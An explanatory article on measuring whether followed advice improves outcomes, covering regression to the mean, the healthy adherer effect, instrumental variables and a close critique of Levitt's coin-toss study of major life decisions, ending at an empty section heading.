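# How followed advice and major life decisions turn out: the field evidence and what it means for judging AI advice

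## How can anyone tell whether advice turned out well?

People ask friends, relatives and paid experts for advice on large decisions such as leaving a job, ending a relationship or going back to study, and many now ask AI chatbots. Research on advice has mostly measured how far people move toward the advice when they decide, and how much they like it. Fewer studies follow up months or years later to find out how people fared. Those studies borrow most of their methods from economics and medical trials, where researchers had already learned that a good result after a treatment can be weak evidence that the treatment helped.

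Suppose a friend advises a woman to quit her job. On the day they talk, she rates her happiness at 4 out of 10. She quits, and six months later she rates it at 6. The friend's advice was only one of the things that happened in those six months, so the two-point rise doesn't show how much the advice helped, though both of them will probably remember it as good.

To credit the advice, one would need to know how happy she would have been in autumn if the friend had told her to stay. This is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person under different advice or after a different action. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Answering Causal Questions Using Observational Data* (2021), a background paper to that year's economics prize, uses the example of finishing high school. A pupil either finishes or does not, so nobody can observe what the same pupil would have earned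 otherwise. If Y(1) is the woman's happiness after quitting and Y(0) is her happiness after staying, the effect of quitting on her is Y(1) − Y(0), and one of the two terms is always missing.

The advice and the action need separate comparisons. She might have quit even if the friend had told her to stay, and then the advice made no difference, even if quitting worked out well. The friend may also have persuaded her to quit when quitting gained her little, because a manager she hated might have left in the summer if she had stayed.

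### Recovery after a low point

People usually ask whether to quit after something like a bad review or a month of poor sleep, when their mood is below its usual level and tends to rise again.

Suppose the woman's happiness normally hovers around 6, and a quarter of any dip typically remains after six months. She asks for advice when her happiness is at 4, 2 points below her norm. Her expected happiness six months later is 6 − 0.25 × 2 = 5.5, a rise of 1.5 points even if neither the friend's advice nor quitting had any effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An adviser who compared every client's happiness before and after the advice would find improvement almost regardless of what the advice was. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

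Economists met the same difficulty with job training. In 1978 Orley Ashenfelter found that people entering government training programmes had seen their earnings fall in the year before they enrolled, so their earnings would probably have recovered somewhat even without the training. In 1986 Robert LaLonde took a training programme that had been evaluated by random assignment and re-estimated its effect using the standard statistical methods for non-random data. The results differed systematically from the experimental ones. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, findings like these helped persuade economists to use designs in which chance determines who gets what.

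### Followers and non-followers

Comparing the happiness of people who followed advice to quit with that of people who received the same advice at a similarly low point but stayed is also unreliable. The recovery that both groups share cancels out, which fixes the problem with the before-and-after comparison, but this comparison fails for a different reason, which a heart trial showed unusually clearly.

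The Coronary Drug Project enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and assigned them at random to one of several drug treatments or to a placebo. Clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, was among the treatments. At each visit clinicians estimated from the pill bottles how much of the prescribed dose a man had taken. In 1980 the investigators published death rates separately for men who had taken at least 80% of their pills and men who had taken less. Curt Furberg recounts the result in the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*:

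| Deaths within five years | Clofibrate | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took at least 80% of pills | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| Took less than 80% | 24.6% | 28.2% |
| Both groups together | 18.2% | 19.4% |

Clofibrate did little or nothing for survival. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) reports that 20.0% of the men randomly assigned to clofibrate died, compared with 20.9% of those assigned to placebo, counting men without usable pill records. In the clofibrate column, the death rate is almost 10 percentage points lower for men who took their pills faithfully than for men who did not. That gap is not evidence that the drug works, because the placebo column has a gap of 13 points and those pills contained no drug. Men who took their pills faithfully were a different sort of patient from men who did not, whichever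 pill they were given.

The investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial to see whether these explained the gap, but it barely changed. The trial had also excluded the least reliable patients, since every candidate first spent two months on placebo and only those who took at least 80% of it could enter.

Other trials have the same pattern. *A meta-analysis of the association between adherence to drug therapy and mortality* (Simpson, Eurich and colleagues, 2006) pooled 21 studies with 46,847 participants, including eight trials with placebo groups. Among people on placebo, the odds of dying were 0.56 times as high for good adherers as for poor ones (95% interval 0.43 to 0.74). The ratio was almost the same, 0.55, for drugs that work. This is usually called the healthy adherer effect. People who take their pills as prescribed may also exercise, keep their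 appointments and eat better, while depression can stop a person taking pills and worsen their health. Selection does not always explain the whole gap. In two trials of drugs that turned out to be harmful, good adherers died more often (ratio 2.90), though that estimate is based on only 53 deaths.

Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, are more hopeful than most that statistics can repair such a comparison. Their earlier reanalysis of the placebo group adjusted for what happened to the men during the trial as well as before it, which shrank the gap from 10.9 points to 2.5, with an interval from −2.1 to 7.0. The more refined models in the 2018 paper put the gap between −0.7 and 4.5 points, but their intervals are very wide, in one case from −12.2 to 13.2, so on their own they could not rule out the original gap. The earlier result is stronger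 evidence that adjustment mostly worked, but it relied on medical histories, laboratory tests and heart recordings, with check-ups every four months for five years. Studies of personal advice seldom have data this detailed.

People who follow advice may already differ from those who don't. Those who quit a job when a friend tells them to may have savings or another offer, or may have half decided already. Any of these could make the following months go better. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4*, a 2024 methods paper, gives a similar example about yoga and psychological distress. Inflexible people are less likely to keep up the classes, so comparing those who persist with those who stop can mislead even within a randomized trial. Comparing people who follow an AI's advice with those who don't can mislead in the same way.

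### Assigning the advice at random

Researchers can seldom order people to quit their jobs or stay in them, but they can randomize what people hear. Medical statisticians have dealt with a similar problem since at least 1941, when Joseph Bell reported a trial of a whooping cough vaccine. Parents were free to refuse the vaccine, so Bell drew two large random groups of children and offered it to one. He then compared all the children in each group, including those in the first group who never had the injection. Random selection had made the groups similar at the start, and including every child in the comparison preserved that similarity.

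The effect of being advised, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is the average difference in outcome between people assigned different advice, whether or not they followed it. Suppose a researcher takes 2,000 people who are considering a big change, and advises a random 1,000 to change and the other 1,000 to stay as they are. In the first group 60% change, and in the second 40% do. Six months later, average happiness is 7.1 in the first group and 7.0 in the second, so the effect of being advised to change rather than to stay is 0.1.

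That looks tiny partly because the advice didn't affect what most of these people did. Suppose for now that nobody does the opposite of what they are told. The 40% who changed after hearing "stay" would then have changed either way, and because the groups are random, so would about 40% of the group told to change. Likewise, the 40% who stayed after hearing "change" would have stayed either way, as would about 40% of the group told to stay. The remaining 20%, called compliers, change if advised to and stay if not.

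Only the compliers acted differently because of the advice, so if advice matters only through what people do, they must account for the whole difference between the groups. A gain of 0.1 across 1,000 people is 100 points of happiness. Spread over 200 compliers, it is half a point each:

effect on compliers = effect of being advised / difference in the share who change = 0.1 / (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.5

Economists call this the local average treatment effect. In 1994, Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist set out the conditions under which the division is valid. The random advice serves as an instrumental variable, which means that it varies by chance, changes what people do, and affects the outcome only through what they do.

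The example also shows why comparing followers with non-followers can mislead. In the group advised to change, the 600 who changed consist of 400 who would have done so anyway and 200 compliers. The 400 who stayed would have stayed regardless of the advice. The 600 and the 400 could differ in happiness even if neither the advice nor the change had any effect.

*Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) analyses an experiment in which researchers sent letters to randomly chosen doctors, urging them to vaccinate patients against flu. About 31% of the patients whose doctors got a letter were vaccinated, against 19% of the others. Hospital visits for flu were 1.5 percentage points lower in the letter group. Dividing that by the 11.9-point difference in vaccination gives an estimated reduction of 12.5 points among patients whose vaccination depended on the letter. Yet a simple comparison of vaccinated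 and unvaccinated patients, using the counts in the paper, shows no benefit, since 8.5% of each group went to hospital. Perhaps doctors were vaccinating their frailer patients, which would have hidden the vaccine's benefit. In the heart trial, selection had the opposite effect and made a benefit appear where there was none.

The flu estimate is also very uncertain, with a standard error of 9 points. This is a general problem with the method, because dividing by a small share of compliers enlarges the noise along with the effect. In the invented example, it multiplies both by five. When advice changes what only a few people do, a study needs to be very large to estimate the effect of the action itself with much precision.

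### What the division assumes

The ratio is valid only if the advice affects the outcome through the action alone. Statisticians call this the exclusion restriction, and Imbens describes it as typically the most controversial assumption in the method. Randomization does not guarantee it. Hull, Kolesár and Walters (2022), in *Labour by Design*, discuss the American draft lottery, which Angrist used to estimate how military service affected later earnings. If some men with unlucky numbers temporarily left the country to avoid service, and this hurt their careers, the lottery affected their earnings even though they never served.

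Advice can affect happiness in many such ways without changing the decision. Someone who hears "quit" and stays may feel restless for months, or may use the thought of leaving to bargain for better hours. Even small effects of this kind can badly distort the estimate, because the division magnifies them too. If merely hearing "change" raised everyone's happiness by 0.05, that would account for half of the 0.1 difference, and the true effect on compliers would be 0.25 instead of 0.5.

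The assumption that nobody does the opposite of the advice may also be wrong. It is plausible for flu letters, since few patients would avoid a vaccine because their doctor had received a reminder. Contrary people seem likelier when the advice concerns a marriage. Suppose 5% of the 2,000 would change only if told to stay, and 25% are compliers. The shares who change are still 60% and 40%, so the researcher couldn't tell from them that anyone was contrary. If changing would make the contrary people a full point happier, the ratio is still 0.5, even though the true effect on compliers is 0.6. The error is modest here but grows with the number of contrary people.

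Another weakness is that researchers usually learn whether people followed advice by asking them. If some people who were advised to change falsely say they did, raising the recorded share who changed from 60% to 70%, the estimated effect on compliers falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The effect of being advised stays at 0.1 because it doesn't depend on what people say they did.

The effect of being advised is the safer measure for judging an adviser, and often the more relevant one, because it covers everyone who heard the advice, including those it only worried. But terrible advice that nearly everyone ignores will have an effect close to zero. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences similarly warns that, in medicine, intention-to-treat analysis may make an unsafe treatment appear safe. The effect on compliers is closer to what a person weighing the decision wants to know, but it describes people whose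 decision advice could change, so it may be a poor guide for someone who is already sure.

When researchers can't randomize a decision, they can sometimes randomize the encouragement or advice people get about it. Dodd and colleagues recommend randomizing encouragement when people would refuse to let chance pick their treatment, and one study of major life decisions used a coin toss to decide the advice. But the results can still be biased if people drop out. Dodd and colleagues note that patients who abandon a treatment often leave the trial at the same time. Similarly, if people who quit a job and regret it are more likely to ignore the follow-up survey, quitting will look better than it was.

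### Which outcome

So far, happiness has been the measure of whether a decision turned out well. Studies of advice use several measures, and the same decision can score well on one and badly on another.

Subjective well-being is a person's own report of happiness, mood or satisfaction with life. A question such as "how happy are you these days?" need not mention the decision. The respondent only has to describe the present, and the researcher uses the comparison group to estimate what the answer would have been if the respondent had decided differently.

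Decision satisfaction is a later judgment that a particular choice was right. To make that judgment, respondents must imagine how their lives would have gone if they had chosen differently. A man may be lonelier after a divorce and still be certain he was right to leave. Another may be cheerful because his health has improved but credit his new job. Regret, the painful sense that another choice would have been better, requires the same imagined comparison. Comparing groups on either measure is also difficult because people who made a change and people who stayed are judging different decisions.

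Researchers can often take external results, such as earnings, employment, exam results and deaths, from records. These results offer some protection against people's motive to justify their own choices. A woman who has given up a salary knows she did so, and has a reason to tell a survey, and herself, that it was worth it. The men in the heart trial did not pose this problem, because they did not know whether they were on clofibrate or placebo. Randomizing the advice cannot remove the motive, because it arises from the action.

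But an accurate record may not measure what the person wanted from the decision. A banker who leaves to teach has chosen to earn less, so researchers who judged the advice by income would count it as a failure. The choice among external measures also matters. Researchers long judged school quality by test scores, until David Card and Alan Krueger looked at pupils' later earnings instead. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that they did so because good schools may build abilities that tests do not capture. When the result is measured matters too. Someone who leaves work to retrain will probably be poorer after six months, even if they are better off by the fifth year.

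## What happened to people who let a coin decide whether to change their lives?

On 23 January 2013 Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago and co-author of *Freakonomics*, launched a website that tossed coins for people who could not make a decision. Some were deciding whether to dye their hair, others whether to end a marriage. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later about what they had done and how happy they were. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020), published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, reports the results.

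The design is close to the invented experiment with 2,000 people, since chance alone determined who was told to change and who was told to stay. Unlike an adviser's recommendation, a coin toss isn't based on any knowledge of the person, so if people who got heads did better, good judgment about their situation can't be the reason. The experiment tests whether undecided people fare better when something pushes them toward a change.

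### Finding people who could not decide

Levitt later said on a University of Chicago podcast that the idea came from a podcast episode in which his co-author, Stephen Dubner, argued that people don't quit often enough. Levitt thought Dubner had no evidence for this, but dozens of listeners wrote in to say they had quit their jobs after hearing the episode. Their response suggested that listeners would readily act on what they heard, so Levitt could use the show's audience to test the claim.

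Levitt wanted people who were already torn over a decision, rather than a cross-section of the public. In the paper he imagines forcing 500 out of 1,000 ordinary married couples to divorce. That would measure the effect of divorce on the average couple, and the effect might well be devastating, but most of those couples weren't considering divorce. Someone close to divorcing needs to know how it turns out for other people in that position. So the launch announcement, Freakonomics' *Having Trouble Making a Big Decision?*, asked people to take part only if they were stuck enough to act on the toss.

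Levitt recruited participants through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, Reddit, the economics blog Marginal Revolution, and articles in the *Financial Times* and *Forbes*. Over about a year, some 165,000 people visited the site, and roughly 23,500 coins were tossed. Levitt told Reddit users in *I am Steven Levitt, author of Freakonomics. Ask me anything!* (2013) that nearly 10,000 people had tossed a coin within the first month. After he removed tosses with technical problems, mostly faulty email addresses, 22,511 remained. The participants tended to be young, male and highly educated.

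Visitors picked a question from a menu or wrote their own. To sort the menu, Levitt asked people outside the experiment to rate the importance of each decision from 1 to 5. The raters largely agreed with one another, and he drew the line at a gap between moving (3.45) and going on a diet (3.0). Ten decisions counted as important:

| Important decision | Tosses |
| --- | --- |
| Quit a job | 2,186 |
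| Break up | 1,686 |
| Go back to school | 1,203 |
| Start a business | 893 |
| Move | 762 |
| Quit smoking | 499 |
| Have a child | 415 |
| Propose marriage | 220 |
| Retire | 120 |
| Adopt | 42 |

These add up to 8,026 tosses, a little over a third of the total. The less important decisions included splurging, getting a tattoo, joining a gym and growing facial hair. Levitt admits that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary (quitting drinking and asking for a raise both fell below it), but he got the same main findings when he used the ratings as a continuous scale.

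Levitt left the questions people wrote themselves out of the happiness analysis because they were too varied to pool. He also left out choices between two new courses, such as which college to attend, because "college A" meant something different for each person. In the remaining 16,465 tosses, one side of the coin meant a change and the other meant carrying on as before. Levitt's paper always calls the side that meant a change heads, although on the website it was occasionally tails.

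### The toss and the surveys

Before the toss, visitors answered questions about themselves, rated their current happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. The average estimate was 42%, and the most common answer was 50%. Visitors who gave a very high or very low estimate saw a page suggesting that they had already made up their minds, and could then leave or toss anyway. Visitors could choose a single toss or the best of three. The best of three was chosen by 56%, and this choice made no clear difference to how they behaved afterwards.

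The site also showed each visitor a randomly chosen fact about the decision. Some people thinking of quitting a job read that job openings had risen by nearly 70% since 2009, while others read that unhappy employees report lower well-being than the unemployed. The facts had no statistically significant effect on what people did, but the coin did, even though it carried no information about the decision.

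People who got heads then read a message encouraging them to make the change within two months. Those who got tails read that they should keep things as they were for at least two months. So someone could fully follow the tails message, make the change in the third month, and be counted in the six-month survey as having made it.

Participants consented to being in a study, but Levitt made its purpose hard to guess. He told them only that they would help researchers understand decision-making, and he added unrelated questions to the surveys. The follow-up emails reminded people which question they had tossed a coin over but not how the coin had landed.

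About 30% of participants named a friend or relative before the toss, and Levitt surveyed those friends and relatives too, two and six months later. He asked them what the participant had done and how happy the participant was, but not whether the decision had been a good one, which he says he regrets.

In his surveys, Levitt counted some attempts as changes. He asked whether people had taken more or less permanent steps, such as leaving a job, but for something like smoking he asked whether they had tried to stop. When participants said they had tried to break a bad habit, their friends reported that the habit was broken in only 21% of cases at two months and 24% at six.

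Levitt offered exclusive podcast material and a prize lottery to get people to answer the surveys. The prizes ranged from T-shirts and books to $1,000 and a trip to Chicago for dinner with Levitt, and Freakonomics later published the winners' names. He told Reddit users that the study could still work if people ignored the coin, as long as they filled in the surveys.

He received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. The number fell partly because he stopped the surveys before 3,655 participants were due their second one. The estimates for important decisions use 4,607 responses at two months and 2,874 at six. Of the participants who had named a friend, 77% answered at least one survey, compared with 58% of the others.

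### How many people followed the coin

If everyone had ignored the coin, about half of actions would have matched it by chance. Two months after the toss, about 63% matched. Levitt concludes that the coin altered 13% of actions, and that people who got heads were 26 percentage points more likely to have made a change than people who got tails.

Compliers, who change on heads and stay on tails, made up 26% of all participants. For roughly half of them, the coin would have matched the choice they'd have made anyway, so it altered the behaviour of the other half, 13% of participants. The happiness results concern all the compliers, although Guo (2016), in *This well-known economist asked people to flip a coin*, a *Washington Post* report, says they concern the 13% whom the coin swayed. Compliers were a much smaller share of the people facing important decisions.

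On important decisions, only about 56% of actions matched the coin in each survey. Levitt estimates that heads raised the chance of a change at two months by 11 percentage points for important decisions and 36 points for less important ones, after adjusting for people's own predictions, their background and which question they had chosen. People followed the coin most often on breaking a bad habit, where over 80% of actions matched it, and going on a diet also ranked near the top. For most of the important decisions, between 55% and 60% of actions matched. The exception was moving, where the coin had no visible effect at two months.

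Early on, people followed tails more often than heads. At two months, only half of those who got heads had made the change, while 75% of those who got tails had not. By six months, roughly 60% of each group had followed the coin, so about 40% of the tails group had made the change, as in the invented example. The overall effect of heads on behaviour shrank slightly, from 25 points at two months to 21 at six. Levitt takes this to mean that the coin partly hastened changes people would have made later. In his estimates, the effect shrank only for the less important decisions, and for the important ones it was still 11 points at six months.

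The coin also affected people who had thought their minds were made up. Among those who had put their chance of changing at 100%, about 80% of the heads group had changed after two months, compared with less than half of the tails group. The coin even affected people who didn't expect to follow it. An earlier working paper, Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2016), splits the people facing important decisions by whether they had expected to follow the toss, and more than half had said they were unlikely to. Heads still raised the chance of changing by 6 percentage points in this group, compared with 17 points among those who had expected to follow it.

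Levitt's simplest explanation for why someone would quit a job because of a coin toss is that many participants were so evenly split between their options that a tiny reason was enough, such as wanting to help science or please the researcher. He also suggests that people may leave a decision to chance because they expect to regret the result less if they didn't choose it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from participants' own reports of what they did. For important decisions, participants and their friends agreed roughly 90% of the time about what the participant had done. Where both answered at two months, 61% of participants had followed the coin by their own accounts and 57% by their friends' accounts. At six months the figures were 55% and 56%. Some participants may have overstated early on how often they followed the coin, but the friends' reports give little reason to think that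 participants invented its effect.

### How happy they were

People who made an important change were happier than people who did not, by 0.8 points at two months and 1.0 at six. As with the heart patients who took their pills, the two groups may have differed to begin with. Those who changed were younger, less educated and less likely to be married, and they had lower incomes. To address this problem, Levitt used the coin toss as an instrumental variable.

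The last column below shows the effect of being advised to change, which he does not emphasize. Each figure is his estimate multiplied by the extra share of people who changed after heads.

| Decisions and survey | Extra share who changed after heads | Effect on compliers (standard error) | Effect of being advised to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Important, two months | 11.1 points | 0.55 (0.50) | 0.06 |
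| Important, six months | 11.2 points | 2.15 (0.65) | 0.24 |
| Less important, two months | 36.4 points | −0.07 (0.12) | −0.03 |
| Less important, six months | 29.5 points | −0.08 (0.19) | −0.02 |

Taken at face value, the 2.15 estimate means that people who made an important change because of the coin were over two points happier six months later than they would have been otherwise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.4. The working paper puts this at about one standard deviation. But among everyone facing an important decision, those who got heads were on average only about a quarter of a point happier than those who got tails (0.112 × 2.153 = 0.24). The 2.15 estimate attributes that whole difference to the compliers, the 11% whose choice depended on the coin (about 320 of the 2,874 people who answered).

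At two months the estimate for important decisions was 0.55, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Perhaps the early weeks of a new job or of being single offset some of the gain. But the intervals at two and six months overlap, so the apparent growth could also be partly noise.

For the less important decisions, Levitt found no clear effect at either date. These data are much more informative than those for the important decisions, because many more people followed the coin. The confidence interval at six months runs from about −0.5 to 0.3, so it is unlikely that diets, tattoos and gym memberships had a large effect on the happiness of the people the coin persuaded. When all the decisions are pooled, the effect of changing is 0.48 at six months, and the effect of being advised to change is 0.10.

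The meaning of these numbers depends on the happiness scale, which Levitt describes inconsistently. In the published article, he calls it a seven-point scale when introducing the survey questions and a ten-point scale when discussing the results. In the working paper, he describes a scale from 1 to 10. The ten-point description must be correct, because mean happiness across all the decisions at six months was 7.06, which is impossible if the top answer is 7.

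Levitt also asked people how happy their friends would say they were. Among compliers on important decisions, changing raised that rating by 1.4 points at six months. It also raised their rating of whether their life had improved since the toss by 0.41, on a scale where 0 means worse, 0.5 means neither and 1 means better.

In the working paper, the six-month gain from important changes was almost the same for men (2.3) and women (2.1), and for people under 30 (2.3) and over 30 (2.1). The gain differed more by income, at 3.1 for people earning above $50,000 and 0.6 for those earning less, and the two-month estimates differed in the same direction. Richer people may find it easier to cope with a gap between jobs or the cost of a second household. But the standard errors are about 0.8 and 1.1, so the difference could be due to chance.

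Levitt takes the main result as evidence that people are too cautious about big changes. In standard economic theory, someone who is truly torn between two options should do about equally well, on average, with either. If torn people gain by changing, he argues, they must have been undervaluing the change or putting it off. On the podcast he said that when anyone asks him for advice, he now finds out whether they really can't decide and, if so, tells them to make the change.

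### Which changes helped

The estimates for individual decisions are far less precise. These are the six-month results for the seven important decisions with at least 150 respondents.

| Decision | Answers | Extra share who changed after heads | Effect on compliers (standard error) | Effect of being advised to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quit a job | 908 | 7.0 points | 5.20 (2.31) | 0.36 |
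| Break up | 573 | 15.7 points | 2.70 (1.26) | 0.42 |
| Go back to school | 464 | 13.3 points | 0.01 (1.28) | 0.00 |
| Move | 319 | 8.7 points | 3.18 (2.78) | 0.28 |
| Start a business | 196 | 7.7 points | 5.26 (5.71) | 0.40 |
| Have a child | 181 | 19.3 points | −0.45 (1.29) | −0.09 |
| Quit smoking | 168 | 14.7 points | −1.10 (2.00) | −0.16 |

Only quitting a job and breaking up have effects that differ clearly from zero. The estimated gain from quitting is 5.2 points, which the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, in *Randomised experiment*, compares to moving from one of the world's least happy countries to one of its happiest. Being advised to quit raised average happiness slightly less than being advised to break up. The estimate for quitting is still larger because Levitt divided the effect of the advice by the share of people it persuaded, and the coin persuaded fewer people to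 quit. If it persuaded 7% of the 908 people who answered, the estimate rests on about 64 people whose decision depended on the coin. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 9.7.

Breaking up also shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. Six months later, people who had broken up were only 0.3 points happier than people who had stayed together, but the estimate based on the coin toss is a gain of 2.7 points for people whose choice the coin changed. For quitting a job, the simple comparison gives a gain of 1.9 points. The gap between 0.3 and 2.7 could arise partly because people who broke up already differed from those who stayed together, and partly because the people whose choice the coin changed were unusually undecided.

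The null results are not evidence that a decision made no difference. The estimate for going back to school is almost exactly zero, but its interval extends about 2.5 points in either direction. Six months is also too early to judge schooling, since most courses would still be under way. Timing also casts doubt on the result for having a child, because few people could have had one within two months of a toss.

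For moving, this division gives no usable estimate because almost nobody followed the coin's advice. At two months, heads had raised the share who moved by just 0.4 percentage points. Dividing the difference in happiness by that gives an effect of 56 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451.

Among the less important decisions, going on a diet raised happiness by 0.75 points at two months, but by six months the estimate had fallen to 0.15 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Splurging may have made people slightly less happy at first. In the published estimates, people who got heads were happier on 12 of the 20 decisions Levitt reports separately and less happy on the other eight, and most of these differences could easily be due to chance. The estimates do not support his recollection on the podcast that people who got heads were happier six months later across essentially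 every decision.

### Whether they thought they had chosen well

At two months Levitt also asked people whether they had made the correct decision and whether they would make the same decision again if they could go back in time. Both questions measure decision satisfaction, and he scored each answer as 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for anything in between.

Among compliers, making a change substantially raised the "correct decision" score, by 0.46 for important decisions and 0.29 for less important ones. Both results are well beyond chance. Their happiness at the same date had not clearly changed, and for the less important decisions the happiness estimate is precise and close to zero. If Levitt had asked only whether people had made the correct decision, he would have concluded that the coin's advice to join a gym, quit drinking or ask for a raise had done them good.

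Whether people judged their decision correct was only weakly related to how happy they were. The correlation was 0.18 at two months. Between judging the decision correct at two months and being happy at six, it was 0.10, so the earlier judgment accounts for about 1% of the variation in later happiness. Happiness at two months predicted happiness at six much better (0.47), partly because the same cheerful people gave high answers both times. Even the two questions about the decision had a correlation of only 0.28 with each other.

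Several things lower these correlations. The question about the decision allowed only three answers, and most people said they would choose the same way again, so their answers varied little. Levitt also pooled all the decisions, including minor ones, such as growing a beard, that are unlikely to affect happiness much. He found somewhat higher correlations for the most important decisions. People's judgments could still be right even if the correlation is weak. A man with a bad back and a sick parent may be right that leaving his job helped and still be less happy than most people who regret their choice.

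People's satisfaction with a decision is a poor measure of how happy they are. Among people deciding whether to quit a bad habit, a coin toss in favor of quitting made them more likely to say that they had chosen correctly and would make the same choice again. Yet their estimated happiness was slightly lower, if it changed at all, and their friends reported that most of those who tried to quit still had the habit.

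## Did changing their lives make the coin-tossers happier?

Levitt's main claim is that people who made an important change because of the coin were about two points happier six months later than they would otherwise have been. Because the tosses were random, the heads and tails groups should have been alike at the start. The estimate could still be wrong if the toss itself affected people's happiness, or if the people who answered the surveys were unusual or untruthful. Levitt checked several of these possibilities by comparing participants' answers with those of the friends and relatives they had named.

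### Feelings about the toss itself

The result of the coin toss could affect people's happiness even if it didn't change what they did. A man who half wants to leave his job may feel let down when he gets tails and is instructed to stay for at least two months. A woman who gets heads may be relieved that the agonizing is over, even if she never quits. Either reaction would make the heads group happier than the tails group, and Levitt's calculation would count the difference as an effect of the changes.

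Dividing by the small share of compliers magnifies any error caused by feelings about the toss itself. On important decisions, the difference in happiness between heads and tails at six months was 0.24 points. If feelings about the toss accounted for 0.05 points of that difference, the estimated effect on compliers would fall from 2.15 to 1.7 points. If they accounted for half of it, the estimate would be about 1.1.

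Levitt states but does not test his assumption that the coin worked only through people's choices. Psychologists have found that random suggestions also stir up feelings. In *Catalyzing decisions*, Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder (2019) asked 78 people to choose the five courses of an imaginary restaurant meal, with a coin toss before each choice. They told half the participants to treat the coin as a suggestion and the other half to ignore it. The first group reported stronger feelings about which dish they preferred (3.9 against 2.1 on a seven-point scale), although their choices did not follow the coin.

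That experiment combined satisfaction and dissatisfaction in one question, so it couldn't show whether people were mostly pleased or disappointed. The second experiment in *Catalyzing decisions*, with 87 people, measured them separately. It used a die that recommended a dish only when it landed on one or two. People felt satisfied after 23% of the rolls that gave a recommendation and 7% of those that did not. They felt dissatisfied after 10% and 7% respectively, which is not a clear difference. This is little evidence of disappointment, but people are unlikely to be very disappointed by a recommendation for the wrong starter.

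People's reactions to a coin toss depend on what they already wanted. In the largest of three experiments in *This outcome feels right!* (Jaffé and Greifeneder, 2021), 114 people rated 50 art posters and, a week or two later, chose between pairs they had rated almost equally. Those who saw a coin toss said its suggestion felt 1.6 points more right, on a seven-point scale, when it favoured the poster they had rated higher. But they were no more likely than people without a coin to choose that poster. If the same happens with jobs, tails will disappoint people who lean toward leaving and heads will disappoint those who lean toward staying, so the direct effect of disappointment on Levitt's estimate could go in either direction.

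Relief at the end of indecision might cancel out too. Jaffé and colleagues describe a friend who tossed a coin to choose between two law jobs. It landed on the side for the prestigious firm with long hours, but he disliked the result and took the other job. The toss ended his indecision, and probably would have whichever way it landed. In experiments summarized by the University of Basel, Douneva, Jaffé and Greifeneder found that people who saw a coin toss wanted less additional information before deciding, though they did not necessarily follow the coin. But in Levitt's study, people who tossed heads were told to act, which would settle the question, while those who tossed tails were told to wait, which could leave it open.

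Levitt's own results provide some evidence against a large direct effect. Feelings about a toss should be strongest soon after it, but on important decisions the difference in happiness between heads and tails was only 0.06 points at two months and 0.24 at six. On less important decisions, heads made no clear difference at either date, so a message to change doesn't seem to cheer people up in general.

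Another comparison gives some reason to suspect that the toss affected happiness directly, not only through the changes people made. On important decisions, the coin changed behaviour nearly three times as often among people who had expected to follow it as among the others. If the coin affected happiness only through those changes, as Levitt assumes, and the changes helped everyone equally, the happiness difference between heads and tails should also be nearly three times as large among expected followers. Multiplying out the six-month figures in Levitt's working paper gives similar differences for the two groups, 0.26 points for expected followers and 0.21 for the others, as one would expect if the toss had a direct effect. At two months, however, the same calculation gives 0.17 and −0.04, which fits Levitt's assumption better. All four figures have standard errors of around 0.1, so the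 comparison can't settle the question. A direct effect probably doesn't explain the whole result, but it could explain part of it.

### How few people the coin moved

An instrumental variable is weak when it barely changes what people do. Calculating the estimate then means dividing by that change, which is close to zero, so a small sampling error in it can greatly alter the result. The usual standard errors become unreliable, and the estimate tends to be biased toward the simple comparison the instrument was meant to replace.

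When a study uses a single instrument, economists measure its strength by dividing its effect on behaviour by the standard error of that effect and squaring the result. They commonly treat a value below 10 as a warning that the instrument may be weak. These are the values at six months, calculated from the figures in Levitt's article.

| Decision | Extra share who changed after heads (standard error) | Strength |
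| --- | --- | --- |
| All important decisions | 11.2 points (1.7) | 43 |
| Break up | 15.7 points (4.0) | 15 |
| Go back to school | 13.3 points (4.2) | 10 |
| Have a child | 19.3 points (7.3) | 7 |
| Quit a job | 7.0 points (3.1) | 5 |
| Quit smoking | 14.7 points (7.8) | 4 |
| Move | 8.7 points (5.3) | 3 |
| Start a business | 7.7 points (7.4) | 1 |

The pooled estimate passes the test easily and the estimate for breaking up also passes, but the estimate for quitting a job does not. Being advised to quit raised average happiness by 0.36 points. The 95% interval for the extra share of people who quit because of the coin runs from about 1 to 13 percentage points. Dividing 0.36 by 0.13 gives a gain of 2.8 points for each of those people, while dividing it by 0.01 gives 36, four times the largest possible rise on a scale from 1 to 10. The published estimate is 5.2, but the data fit a value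 such as 3 almost as well.

Another reason to expect 5.2 to be too high is that its standard error was 2.3, so it had to exceed about 4.5 points to be statistically significant. Any significant estimate for quitting would therefore be huge, even if the true gain was modest. Levitt also reported separate six-month estimates for 20 decisions, and about one of these would be significant by chance even if none of the changes affected happiness.

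The economist Michael Murray (2006) discusses tests that stay reliable when an instrument is weak. A simple way to avoid the problem here is to skip the division and just compare the happiness of people who got heads with that of people who got tails. For quitting, the difference is 0.36, with a standard error of roughly 0.15. That is fairly good evidence that the advice to quit helped these people a little, but it isn't enough to estimate precisely how much quitting itself helped.

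Pooling the important decisions makes the instrument strong enough, but the pooled result depends heavily on two of them, quitting a job and breaking up. These two supplied about half of the respondents but account for roughly four-fifths of the total gain, calculated by multiplying each decision's effect of being advised to change by its number of respondents. For the other respondents, the average effect of being advised to change was only about 0.09 points.

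### Who answered the surveys

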